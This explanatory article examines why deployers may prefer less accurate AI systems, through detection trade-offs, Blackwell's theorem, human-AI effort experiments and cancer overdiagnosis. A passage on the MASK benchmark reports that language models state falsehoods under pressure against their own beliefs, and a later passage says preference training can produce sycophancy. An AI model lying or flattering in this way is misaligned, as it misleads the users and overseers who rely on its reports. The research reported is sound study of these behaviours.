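# How deployment incentives can penalize AI systems that are more correct

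## What does it mean for a more correct system to be penalized?

Organisations that buy AI systems generally want accurate ones, but accuracy can cost them money. Suppose a vendor offers a food plant a camera system that would reveal fecal contamination on its produce. Once the plant knows about the contamination, it must pay to remove it, perhaps by halting production or recalling goods, so it may be better off declining the offer. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) draws this possibility from interviews across the food industry.

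A more correct system is penalized when the organisation using it would be better off with a less correct one, other things being equal. A hospital that turns down an accurate scanner because it costs twice as much is penalizing its price, not its accuracy. The food plant's case is different because the plant might not want the camera even if it were free, fast and easy to run.

### Three senses of "more correct"

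Correctness covers at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others. The most familiar is detection, which means finding more of the real cases, such as tumours in mammograms, faults in a program or bacteria on lettuce.

A system can also be more correct about its own reliability. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right, so that a well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the replies with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

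B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and overstating confidence worsens the expected score. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.24 when it states 60% and about 0.36 when it states 95%. Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25% every time, scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. The paper also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, and its Brier score was the same to three decimal places (0.103) as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper reports as the best calibrated. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful, because random guessing with a constant 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

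The remaining sense is candour, which means reporting facts that someone would rather not hear. It differs from accuracy because a model can hold the right answer and give another. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this gap in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first raised a fact in a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate it. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie whenever the statement made under pressure contradicted that belief. They measured accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are historical, but the method still shows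 that accuracy and honesty can diverge and that a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other.

MASK counts outright falsehoods, which are only one way to lack candour. A model that dodges the question does not count as lying, though a dodge might satisfy a deployer who dislikes bad news.

### Who pays and who gains

Whether correctness is worth having depends on who is judging, and four parties are usually involved. The developer trains the AI model. The deployer chooses a system, sets it up and puts it to use. The user reads or acts on the output, and the affected party bears the consequences of a finding or a miss without having chosen the system. The EU's AI Act draws similar distinctions. Its list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) describes a "provider", roughly the developer, as developing a system and placing it on the market, and a "deployer" as using it under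 its own authority. It mentions "affected persons" separately from both. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a company builds a fraud detector for its own website.

In the food plant example, the deployer is the plant, the user is perhaps a quality manager, and the affected parties are the people who eat the lettuce and the workers who handle it. The plant pays for every discarded crate. Most of the benefit goes to consumers who avoid falling ill, who will never know it and pay the plant nothing in return. The plant may get something back through its reputation, but there is no reason to expect that to match what it paid.

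Breast screening divides the harm from errors differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that false alarms cause anxiety among the women screened and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures, which the health system also pays for. False alarms therefore hurt both the health system that deploys the AI and the women screened, whereas a missed cancer harms the patient first.

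### Better detection and lower thresholds

Any argument about penalties for detection must distinguish a better detector from one that only raises more flags. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real cases, which is what the person reviewing the flags experiences.

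Take 10,000 cases of which 100 are real, a base rate of 1%, and give them to two imaginary systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 98% |
| True findings, of 100 real cases | 70 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 harmless cases | 297 | 198 |
| All flags | 367 | 288 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 31% |

B is better on every line. It finds 20 more real cases and raises 99 fewer false alarms, yet more than two thirds of its flags are false because the base rate is low. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were real, B would produce 9 true findings and about 200 false alarms, a positive predictive value of about 4%.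 With 1,000 real cases, it would be 83%. The same system can therefore seem excellent to one deployer and a nuisance to another who sees fewer real cases.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold finds more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose System A's deployer lowers the threshold until A, like B, catches 90 of the 100 real cases, and specificity drops to 90%. A now raises 990 false alarms, five times as many as B, for the same 90 true findings. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains that, for any one measuring system, changing the threshold cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity. Raising both requires better discrimination, meaning a score that separates real cases from harmless ones more cleanly. So a team that switches off a detector because of a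 badly chosen threshold has not necessarily penalized correctness, and may only have rejected a bad setting.

Improvements like the one from A to B do occur. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, compared two ways of reading mammograms. Radiologists with AI support reached a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. More cancers came to light at no cost in false alarms, which a lower threshold could not have achieved. (The gain belongs to radiologists and software together, since the trial did not test the software alone.)

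Other results are harder to classify. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service and reported a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. For every 1,000 women, that means nearly two more cancers found and about nine more false alarms. This pattern alone could come from better discrimination, a lower threshold for flagging a mammogram, or both. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on how the benefit of finding a cancer early compares with the harm of a needless recall.

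A deployer may prefer System A even though System B finds more true cases and raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the deployer pays t to deal with each true finding, f to check each false alarm, and nothing for cases that nobody finds. System A then costs it 70t + 297f, and System B costs 90t + 198f. B is more expensive whenever 20t exceeds 99f, which happens when a true finding costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. In a food plant where a false alarm means a second swab and a true finding means a recall, the ratio is far higher than that. The result can reverse if the deployer also pays for misses. If each missed case costs it m, B is cheaper whenever 20(t − m) is less than 99f, which is always true if a miss costs at least as much as a finding. The deployer's preference therefore depends largely on whether it bears the cost of the harm from cases it misses.

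### Where a penalty can act

When a system's correctness works against a deployer's interests, the deployer can decline to buy the system, stop using it, or configure it differently. The developer can also respond by changing how it trains the next model.

The choice to buy or keep a system is the most direct of these, and the hardest to observe from outside, because a system that nobody installed leaves no record of what it would have found. Internal documents sometimes reveal a similar choice. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces stories that Reuters published in late 2025, based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, a special team cut ads for scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and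 by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that the chief executive had asked for more effort against scams, not less. The case involves a team and its tools rather than a single AI model, but Meta faced the same kind of decision, whether to keep something whose correct findings cost it money.

Configuration covers everything a deployer can adjust without replacing the system, such as the threshold, the categories of finding it reports and the action that follows a flag. Many of these adjustments are good practice. When the British evaluation moved from old mammograms to live use at 12 sites, the threshold had to be recalibrated because the new data were different. But a deployer can also set the threshold to limit the number of expensive findings. The Meta papers describe automated systems that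 estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and a rule that Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suspected advertisers below that threshold pay more for their ads. If the estimates are well calibrated, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% are committing fraud, but the rule lets them keep advertising. A high threshold helps protect legitimate businesses, which a wrongful ban can ruin, but another document suggests that revenue was a factor. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not to take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the papers as a whole give a selective view.

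Taken at face value, such a limit would treat a drop in false alarms differently from a rise in correct detections. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake counted against the allowance along with the scams, so a detector with fewer false alarms would let the team remove more fraud. Once the team had used up the allowance, though, further correct detections would lead to no action. Meta is both developer and deployer here, and the people who lose money to the scams are affected parties with no say over the threshold.

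Training has wider effects than either of these choices. Developers collect preference feedback (ratings, choices and usage data that show which outputs people favour) and use it to shape later models. If people favour answers that agree with them, training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, even if nobody decided to sacrifice accuracy. Training can also harm calibration; ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probability estimates. While a deployer's threshold affects one site and can be reset quickly, a habit learned in training reaches every deployer that uses the model, including those that would have paid for the more correct version.

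Penalizing a more correct system is sometimes reasonable. A correct finding can be useless, like a real fault in software that nobody runs any more, or harmful, as in overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a disease that would never have hurt the patient. A team that can check only 100 flags a week may also reasonably refuse a system that raises 288, however good the flags are. One way to tell whether a penalty is justified is to ask whether the affected party, with the same information as the deployer, would also have preferred to leave the case alone. A patient with a harmless tumour might well have preferred that, but someone about to eat the contaminated lettuce probably would not.

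## How can better information leave a deployer worse off?

A result in statistics suggests that better information cannot leave a deployer worse off. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which source X is more informative than source Y if a person with X can do at least as well as a person with Y in every decision problem, whatever their mistakes cost. This is equivalent to a simpler test, which is whether someone with X could reproduce Y by adding noise. Blackwell proved the equivalence in 1951 for questions with two possible answers, such as whether lettuce is contaminated or clean, and in 1953 for the general case.

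The easy half of Blackwell's theorem, which is the half that matters for deployers, is that a lone decision-maker who can ignore information without penalty is never worse off for having more of it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a better-informed person can always discard information and do whatever the worse-informed person would have done.

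The imaginary System A flags 70% of real cases and 3% of harmless ones, while System B flags 90% and 2%. A deployer who owns B can imitate A by discarding about 22% of B's flags at random and adding flags to a random 1.5% or so of the cases B didn't flag. Among 10,000 cases of which 100 are real, this produces on average 70 true findings and 297 false alarms, the same as A. Randomly discarding and adding flags cannot make A perform as well as B.

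For two yes/no tests, Blackwell's comparison depends on how far each result should move a person's beliefs. With B, a flag raises the probability that a case is real from 1% to 31%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.10%. With A, the figures are 19% and 0.31%. B is more informative because it moves beliefs further in both directions. Lowering A's threshold until it matches B's 90 true findings does not make A more informative in this sense. The probability that an unflagged case is real falls to 0.11%, but the probability that a flagged case is real also falls, to 8%. The theorem therefore does not rank the two settings, and some deployers would prefer the old one and others the new one.

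### Where the theorem stops applying

Blackwell's decision-maker works alone, can ignore a signal without penalty, and needs to consider only their own gains and losses. Deployers differ from this decision-maker in several ways.

Even accurate reports can overload a small team, because someone has to look at each flag to know whether it can be ignored.

Better information can leave a deployer worse off because courts or regulators may see it too. The law may treat a known risk more severely than an unknown one, and the deployer will have known about the risk even if it ignored the finding.

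Better information may also change how people behave. Employees who trust an accurate AI might stop checking its work, so their employer would have a better AI but get less effort from them.

The deployer may also bear little of the harm from a missed case, but this alone does not make better information leave it worse off. A food company that doesn't care about its customers and is free to ignore a positive swab is no worse off with a more accurate one. Better accuracy can leave the company worse off when it has to act on what it finds, because it then pays for a benefit that goes to somebody else.

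### What the deployer pays and what society pays

Some invented costs show how large the gap can be. Reviewing any flag costs the deployer 10, and acting on a true finding costs it another 200. Each missed case costs the deployer 100, perhaps through complaints and lost customers, but costs society as a whole 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flags, at 10 each | 3,670 | 2,880 |
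| Acting on true findings, at 200 each | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Missed cases, at 100 each | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total for the deployer** | **20,670** | **21,880** |
| Missed cases, at 1,000 each | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| **Total for society** | **47,670** | **30,880** |

System B costs the deployer 1,210 more than System A but saves society 16,790. Moving from A to B adds 4,000 in action costs and saves 790 in reviews, a net increase of 3,210, and it avoids 20 missed cases. If each missed case costs the deployer m, the deployer prefers B only when 20m exceeds 3,210, or when m exceeds 160.5. In this example, bearing about a sixth of the harm from each missed case is enough to make the deployer's choice match society's.

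The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of reviewing. If each flag costs 50 to review instead of 10, B's shorter list saves 3,950 in reviews, which almost covers the cost of the extra action. The deployer then prefers B if a miss costs it more than 2.5.

The example also assumes that the deployer must run a detector and act on the results, but can choose which detector. A rule that requires a plant to test its produce and recall whatever fails, but sets no standard for how good the test must be, would create this situation. Without that obligation, the deployer would never have a reason to pick A over B at the same price. At m = 100, its cheapest option would be to have no detector, since 100 missed cases would cost it only 10,000. If it could ignore flags, it would ignore those from both systems, and B would be no worse for it than A, as Blackwell's theorem requires. B would become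 worth using once a miss cost the deployer more than 232, and A only once a miss cost it more than 252.

### Would a firm want a less reliable AI?

Even a deployer that bears the full harm of every miss may hesitate to adopt a better AI if its staff would respond by working less. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which an employee and an AI both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The AI succeeds with probability E and costs nothing to run. The employee succeeds with probability e, which rises with effort. To the firm, the employee's favourite project is worth only a fraction α of the firm's own favourite, so α measures how well their interests agree.

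If the AI has the final say, the firm's expected payoff, counting its best project as 1, is

u = E + (1 − E)eα

The employee's work matters only when the AI fails. A better AI fails less often, so the employee has less reason to work hard. In the paper's simplest version, where the cost of effort rises with its square, the employee chooses e = 1 − E and the payoff becomes

u = E + (1 − E)²α

With α = 0.8, a firm without AI gets a payoff of 0.8. If it adopts an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, its payoff falls to about 0.69, because the employee's drop in effort outweighs the AI's contribution. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the firm does better than with no AI. A perfect AI still gives the highest payoff, and the firm would let it make the decision.

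These numbers rest on the generous assumption that an employee working without AI always finds the answer. If the employee instead cares half as much about the result, and so succeeds only half the time when working alone, the same algebra gives the firm a payoff that rises with every improvement in the AI. More generally, Athey and colleagues state that the firm always wants a better AI if its interests and the employee's are far enough apart, or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. Their model shows that a firm could rationally choose a less reliable AI, but they did not try to measure how often the conditions for this hold.

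The paper also describes an "antagonistic" AI, which the firm deliberately biases towards options that the employee dislikes. If the employee has the final say, the possibility of a recommendation they dislike gives them a reason to gather information. An antagonistic AI need not be less accurate, though. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An AI trained on their past decisions would learn the same bias and keep them happy. An unbiased AI would conflict with their preferences, and might push them to read every application so that they could argue for the candidate they wanted. The more correct system would then also produce more effort, though the firm may not want that effort spent on defending the managers' favourites.

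### Dell'Acqua's theorem

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* applies a similar idea to a recruiter who decides which candidates to interview. An AI scores each candidate, and the recruiter can use the score to work out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can rely on the score or spend effort C studying the application to learn the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so studying is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, where the score leaves real doubt. A more precise AI gives more confident scores, so the recruiter is in doubt less often and studies fewer applications.

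Dell'Acqua proved that the recruiter and AI together can therefore make less accurate decisions when the AI is more precise. Their accuracy follows a U shape as the AI improves. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter studies every candidate, and when the AI never errs, but it is lower in between. The figures below are calculated from his model, assuming that half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

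| AI's accuracy on its own | Applications the recruiter studies | Accuracy of the two together | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

The last column shows how this fits with Blackwell's result. The recruiter is a lone decision-maker and gains from every improvement in the AI, partly by working less. An employer who cares about accurate decisions but not about the recruiter's effort can be worse off from the same improvement.

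The theorem assumes that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that it is unrealistic. He argued that if effort only improved accuracy, the tension would remain but the U would become a J, so that a useless AI would no longer match a perfect one. If careful study gives the right answer 80% of the time, skipping it hurts the deployer only when the AI's answer is less than 80% likely to be right. In other cases, a recruiter who trusts the AI makes fewer mistakes than one who studies the case.

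### The recruiter experiment

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had measured people's mathematical skill and told the recruiters to judge candidates on that skill alone, so he knew the right answer for each one. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis excludes the first 12 résumés, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

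For each AI, the table shows the average of the group without an AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score from 1 to 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
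| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI did slightly better than those with the 85%-accurate AI, but the evidence is thin. The gap is about 0.2 on the 10-point score, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. The gap in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain it. The less accurate AI may have helped recruiters match their confidence to their judgement more than it improved the judgement itself.

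The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, and they followed its advice less often (an estimated 53% of the time, against 74%). But they did not open noticeably more sections of the résumés, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking, or hesitating, over much the same information. Most of the benefit came from recruiters who described themselves as experienced. With the perfect AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they overruled it more.

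Recruiters who used the 85% AI would have been about ten percentage points more accurate if they had accepted its every recommendation. Collins asks in *Human-AI collaboration* whether the result is better with the human asleep, and in this experiment it would have been. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have gained far more by letting the better AI decide than by replacing it with the worse one. Dell'Acqua's case for a worse AI therefore needs some other reason to keep people involved. He mentions one, that applicants can learn to write résumés that fool an algorithm.

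### Evidence from newer systems

Dell'Acqua took his two imperfect AIs from an earlier experiment in which software engineers built models to predict mathematical skill. Those models are far simpler than current systems, and there appears to be no direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. A replication would have to randomly assign people a better or worse AI, whereas most recent experiments compare people with and without help from one AI. These experiments do test the mechanism, which is that people check less when they have an AI to rely on.

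Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This supports the mechanism but weakens the conclusion that a deployer should want a worse AI, because the AI's help sometimes improved accuracy despite the lost vigilance.

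Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that teams checking published research with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and detected fewer major errors. The same pattern could leave a deployer worse off if its losses come mainly from major errors.

Practice may also change how much an AI helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers working without assistance improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two waves of experiments, and AI assistance that had helped them in the earlier wave gave no significant benefit in the later one. Average results have been disappointing on other tasks too. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, because a team can do worse than the better partner and still beat the person working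 without AI, as the recruiters with the 75% AI did.

A deployer can try to restore supervisors' lost attention by paying them to stay vigilant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay this requires rises as the AI becomes more accurate. As errors become rarer, human inspectors miss a larger share of them, so each error caught costs more to find.

Skills can fade along with attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a firm that wants its staff to remain able to work without the AI. Staff learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. The share of cases on which they must stay fully engaged is

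h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure and γ is how fast unused skill erodes. As π falls, h rises towards 1. With the paper's figures for radiology, doctors would have to read 92% of cases without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying it. The figure is sensitive to one assumption. If checking a correct AI output builds half as much skill as catching a wrong one, the requirement drops to 67%. In this model a more reliable AI carries a real extra cost, but only for a deployer that needs its staff as a fallback.

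### Showing people less of the same AI

A firm worried about how its staff use an AI can keep the model as it is and change what they see of its output. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI trained on about 300,000 applicants had estimated the probability that each borrower would repay on time. Depending on the round, the specialists saw no AI output, the estimated probability, or only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

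A yes/no message derived from a probability cannot be more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than the probability itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong proved that showing the full score is best for a person who combines evidence perfectly. Blackwell's theorem assumes that skill, but their method is meant for people who lack it. Suppose a specialist gives too much weight to a personal impression and rejects an applicant with a score of 55%, although approval is the better bet. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the specialist cannot tell 55% from 95% and is more likely to approve. The coarser message helps because it groups cases that people tend to get wrong with cases that they get right.

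The specialists decided correctly in 74% of cases with the 50% cut-off, compared with about 70% when they saw the full probability and 68% without AI. They were also about 7% faster than with the full probability. With a cut-off of 30% or 70%, they were no more accurate than without AI. Discarding information helped only when the designers put the cut-off where their theory recommended, at the point where the AI's estimate alone would justify approval.

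Many of the specialists wanted less information. When they could choose, 69 picked the full probability, 45 a yes/no message and 35 no AI. Those who chose the yes/no message would have paid an average of 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus for it, and 2.4 cents for the full probability. Those who preferred no AI would have paid less than a cent for the message and would have needed a small payment to accept the probability. These valuations are noisy. Even the people who chose the full probability valued the yes/no message slightly more (3.1 cents) than the probability (2.5 cents).

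As in the recruiter experiment, the AI would have done better alone. Following it every time would have given 82% accuracy, because the specialists' own judgement added nothing the AI had not already taken into account. Coarsening is therefore a fix for situations where a person must make the final decision, as lenders often require for legal reasons. It may not work everywhere. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which a form of coarsening did not help people checking facts.

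The loan experiment gives a deployer a reason to hide part of an accurate model's output from some users, but not to buy a less accurate model, since a yes/no message built on worse estimates would be wrong more often. A deployer who hides the full scores can also show them again at any time, and can still use them for audits or for deciding which cases need a second look.

### When the deployer's costs enter training

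A deployer's preferences can also unintentionally make the model itself worse. Hospitals usually regard a missed case of pneumonia as far more serious than a false alarm. Engineers often build this preference into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, by giving missed cases more weight than false alarms. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with a simpler one, in which engineers train the model with equal weights and then adjust its predictions for the hospital's preferences.

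The researchers gave the condition of interest 99 times the weight of the others and trained each model five times. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the model that was trained normally and adjusted afterwards had 7% lower error than the model trained on the weighted measure, even though the comparison used that same measure. Adjusting afterwards also gave lower error on average in the other four X-ray set-ups, by 1.4% to 6.2%, and in two tests with everyday images, by 15% and 27%. The benefit for final decisions was smaller. A score that combined correct diagnoses with the hospital's weights rose by about 6% for pneumonia and did not change for two of the other chest conditions.

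The explanation is that a loss function does two jobs. It determines how a model should answer given what it knows, and it also determines how much the model gains from learning more. Suppose the true probability of pneumonia, judging from the X-ray, is q. With weights of 99 to 1, the answer that minimises the expected loss is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets an answer of 92%, one with a 50% chance gets 99%, and one with a 90% chance gets 99.9%. These answers are appropriately cautious, but they barely distinguish a 50% chance from a 90% chance. A model that cannot distinguish those two patients is therefore penalized very little, so training does little to teach it the difference. The same algebra applies in reverse for a deployer that mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

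Blackwell's theorem explains why the order of the two steps matters. A deployer can always make a well-informed model's answers more or less cautious, but no later adjustment can restore distinctions the model never learned. Autor and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that heavy weights in training might do no harm where the early stages of learning are very easy. Within those limits, a deployer for which some errors are worse than others does better to account for this when setting the threshold than during training, even by its own measure of success.

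## When does finding more disease count against a screening system?

Missing a harmless tumour hurts nobody, whereas the examples so far have assumed that every missed case harms somebody. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. Further tests would show that a patient with a false alarm has no cancer, but here they confirm the cancer, and the patient usually goes on to have treatment that cannot help.

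Whether a finding is an overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour. *Screening and overdiagnosis* explains that the term also covers patients who die of something else before the cancer would have caused symptoms. The same tumour might therefore be worth finding at 50 but not at 85, and no detector could make that distinction from the tumour's appearance.

### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

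Doctors cannot identify an overdiagnosed patient. Once they remove a tumour, they never learn what it would have done, and a patient who stays healthy afterwards looks the same whether the operation saved her life or achieved nothing. Researchers have to estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing groups of people.

The comparison must allow for lead time, which is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would have. It gives a screened group more diagnoses than an unscreened one even if every tumour is dangerous. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* describes how to separate lead time from overdiagnosis. When screening stops, diagnoses in the screened group should drop below those in the unscreened group, because screening has already found the tumours that would now be causing symptoms. If this drop is as large as the earlier excess, there is no evidence of overdiagnosis,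 but if the excess persists, there is strong evidence of it.

Suppose doctors diagnose 360 breast cancers between the ages of 50 and 69 in a group of women invited to screening, and 300 in a similar group without screening. After 70, when screening ends, they diagnose 160 in the invited group and 200 in the other. The invited group had 60 more diagnoses before 70 and 40 fewer afterward, so about 20 women received a diagnosis they would never have received without screening. A researcher who stopped counting at 70 would have estimated 60.

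Studies rarely follow women for long enough to measure overdiagnosis directly. According to *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, an ideal trial would never screen its control group and would follow both groups for more than two decades, but no trial has done both. Researchers therefore rely on assumptions about lead time, and published estimates of overdiagnosis range from under 5% to around 50%. In one Italian programme, women in the screening age groups had 36.2% more breast cancers than expected, but the excess fell to 4.6% after the correction in *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography after adjustment for lead time*.

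A recent estimate of overdiagnosis from Slovenia is much higher, at 33% of the cancers found by screening (95% confidence interval 25% to 43%). The country introduced breast screening region by region between 2008 and 2019, so *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) could compare women who had been invited with women who had not. A model in which every tumour eventually progresses needed an average lead time of 3.8 years to explain the extra diagnoses. The data fitted better if 30% of the cancers found by screening would never have progressed and the rest had an average lead time of 1.8 years. Another 3% would have progressed too slowly to matter before the woman died of something else.

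By contrast, Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* that a study of more than 57,000 women estimated that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers in Britain's programme were overdiagnosed. Differences in method probably explain much of the ninefold gap between the two European programmes. The gap also means that a health service deciding whether to look harder for breast cancer does not know, even roughly, what share of the cancers it already finds are overdiagnosed.

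### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The evidence is much clearer for thyroid cancer in South Korea, where doctors found far more disease without using AI. The national cancer screening programme that began in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but doctors and hospitals often offered an ultrasound scan of it for an extra $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, while mortality from the disease had remained stable. Gilbert Welch argued in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that the death rate would not have stayed flat if screening were saving lives.

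*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) makes it unlikely that mortality stayed flat because treatment improved just enough to offset a rise in dangerous cancers. The study reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients. Incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008, and tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. Median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased.

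The extra diagnoses harmed many patients. Nearly all the patients diagnosed were treated, and about two thirds had their whole thyroid removed, so they must take replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disrupts calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Diagnoses later fell sharply. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* put incidence at 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006, 115.0 in 2012 and 63.5 in 2015, with no corresponding movement in mortality. (The levels differ between studies because they use different data and age adjustments.)

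*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) complicates this story by counting deaths among patients instead of in the whole population. Patients diagnosed in 2013 had 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years of follow-up, while those diagnosed in 2018 had 2.70. Some increase is inevitable when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, because the remaining patients are sicker on average. But incidence in this study fell by only about 45% from its peak. If deaths had stayed the same, that would have raised the death rate per patient to about 1.8 times its earlier level, but the rate rose to 3.6 times. Patients diagnosed in 2018 also had at most two years of follow-up, which gives more weight to early deaths. Kim and colleagues ask whether doctors are now overlooking some high-risk patients. Deaths in the population were still falling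 in 2015, so the case against mass thyroid screening stands, but looking less hard may also have harmed some patients.

### What an AI learns from a pathologist's label

Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Welch argued in 2019 that AI could make overdiagnosis worse. Pathologists define cancer by how cells and tissue look at one moment, but patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death. A detector trained on images labelled by pathologists learns to find what pathologists call cancer. They predicted that such diagnoses would be more consistent but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in Healthcare IT News).

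Adamson and Welch applied the argument to mammograms in the Miami Herald article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. An AI that picks up subtler abnormalities will lead to more biopsies, and pathologists will have to judge smaller and more ambiguous pieces of tissue, on which they often disagree. Adamson and Welch also expected AI to make diagnosis faster and cheaper, so doctors would examine more people and have more opportunities to overdiagnose.

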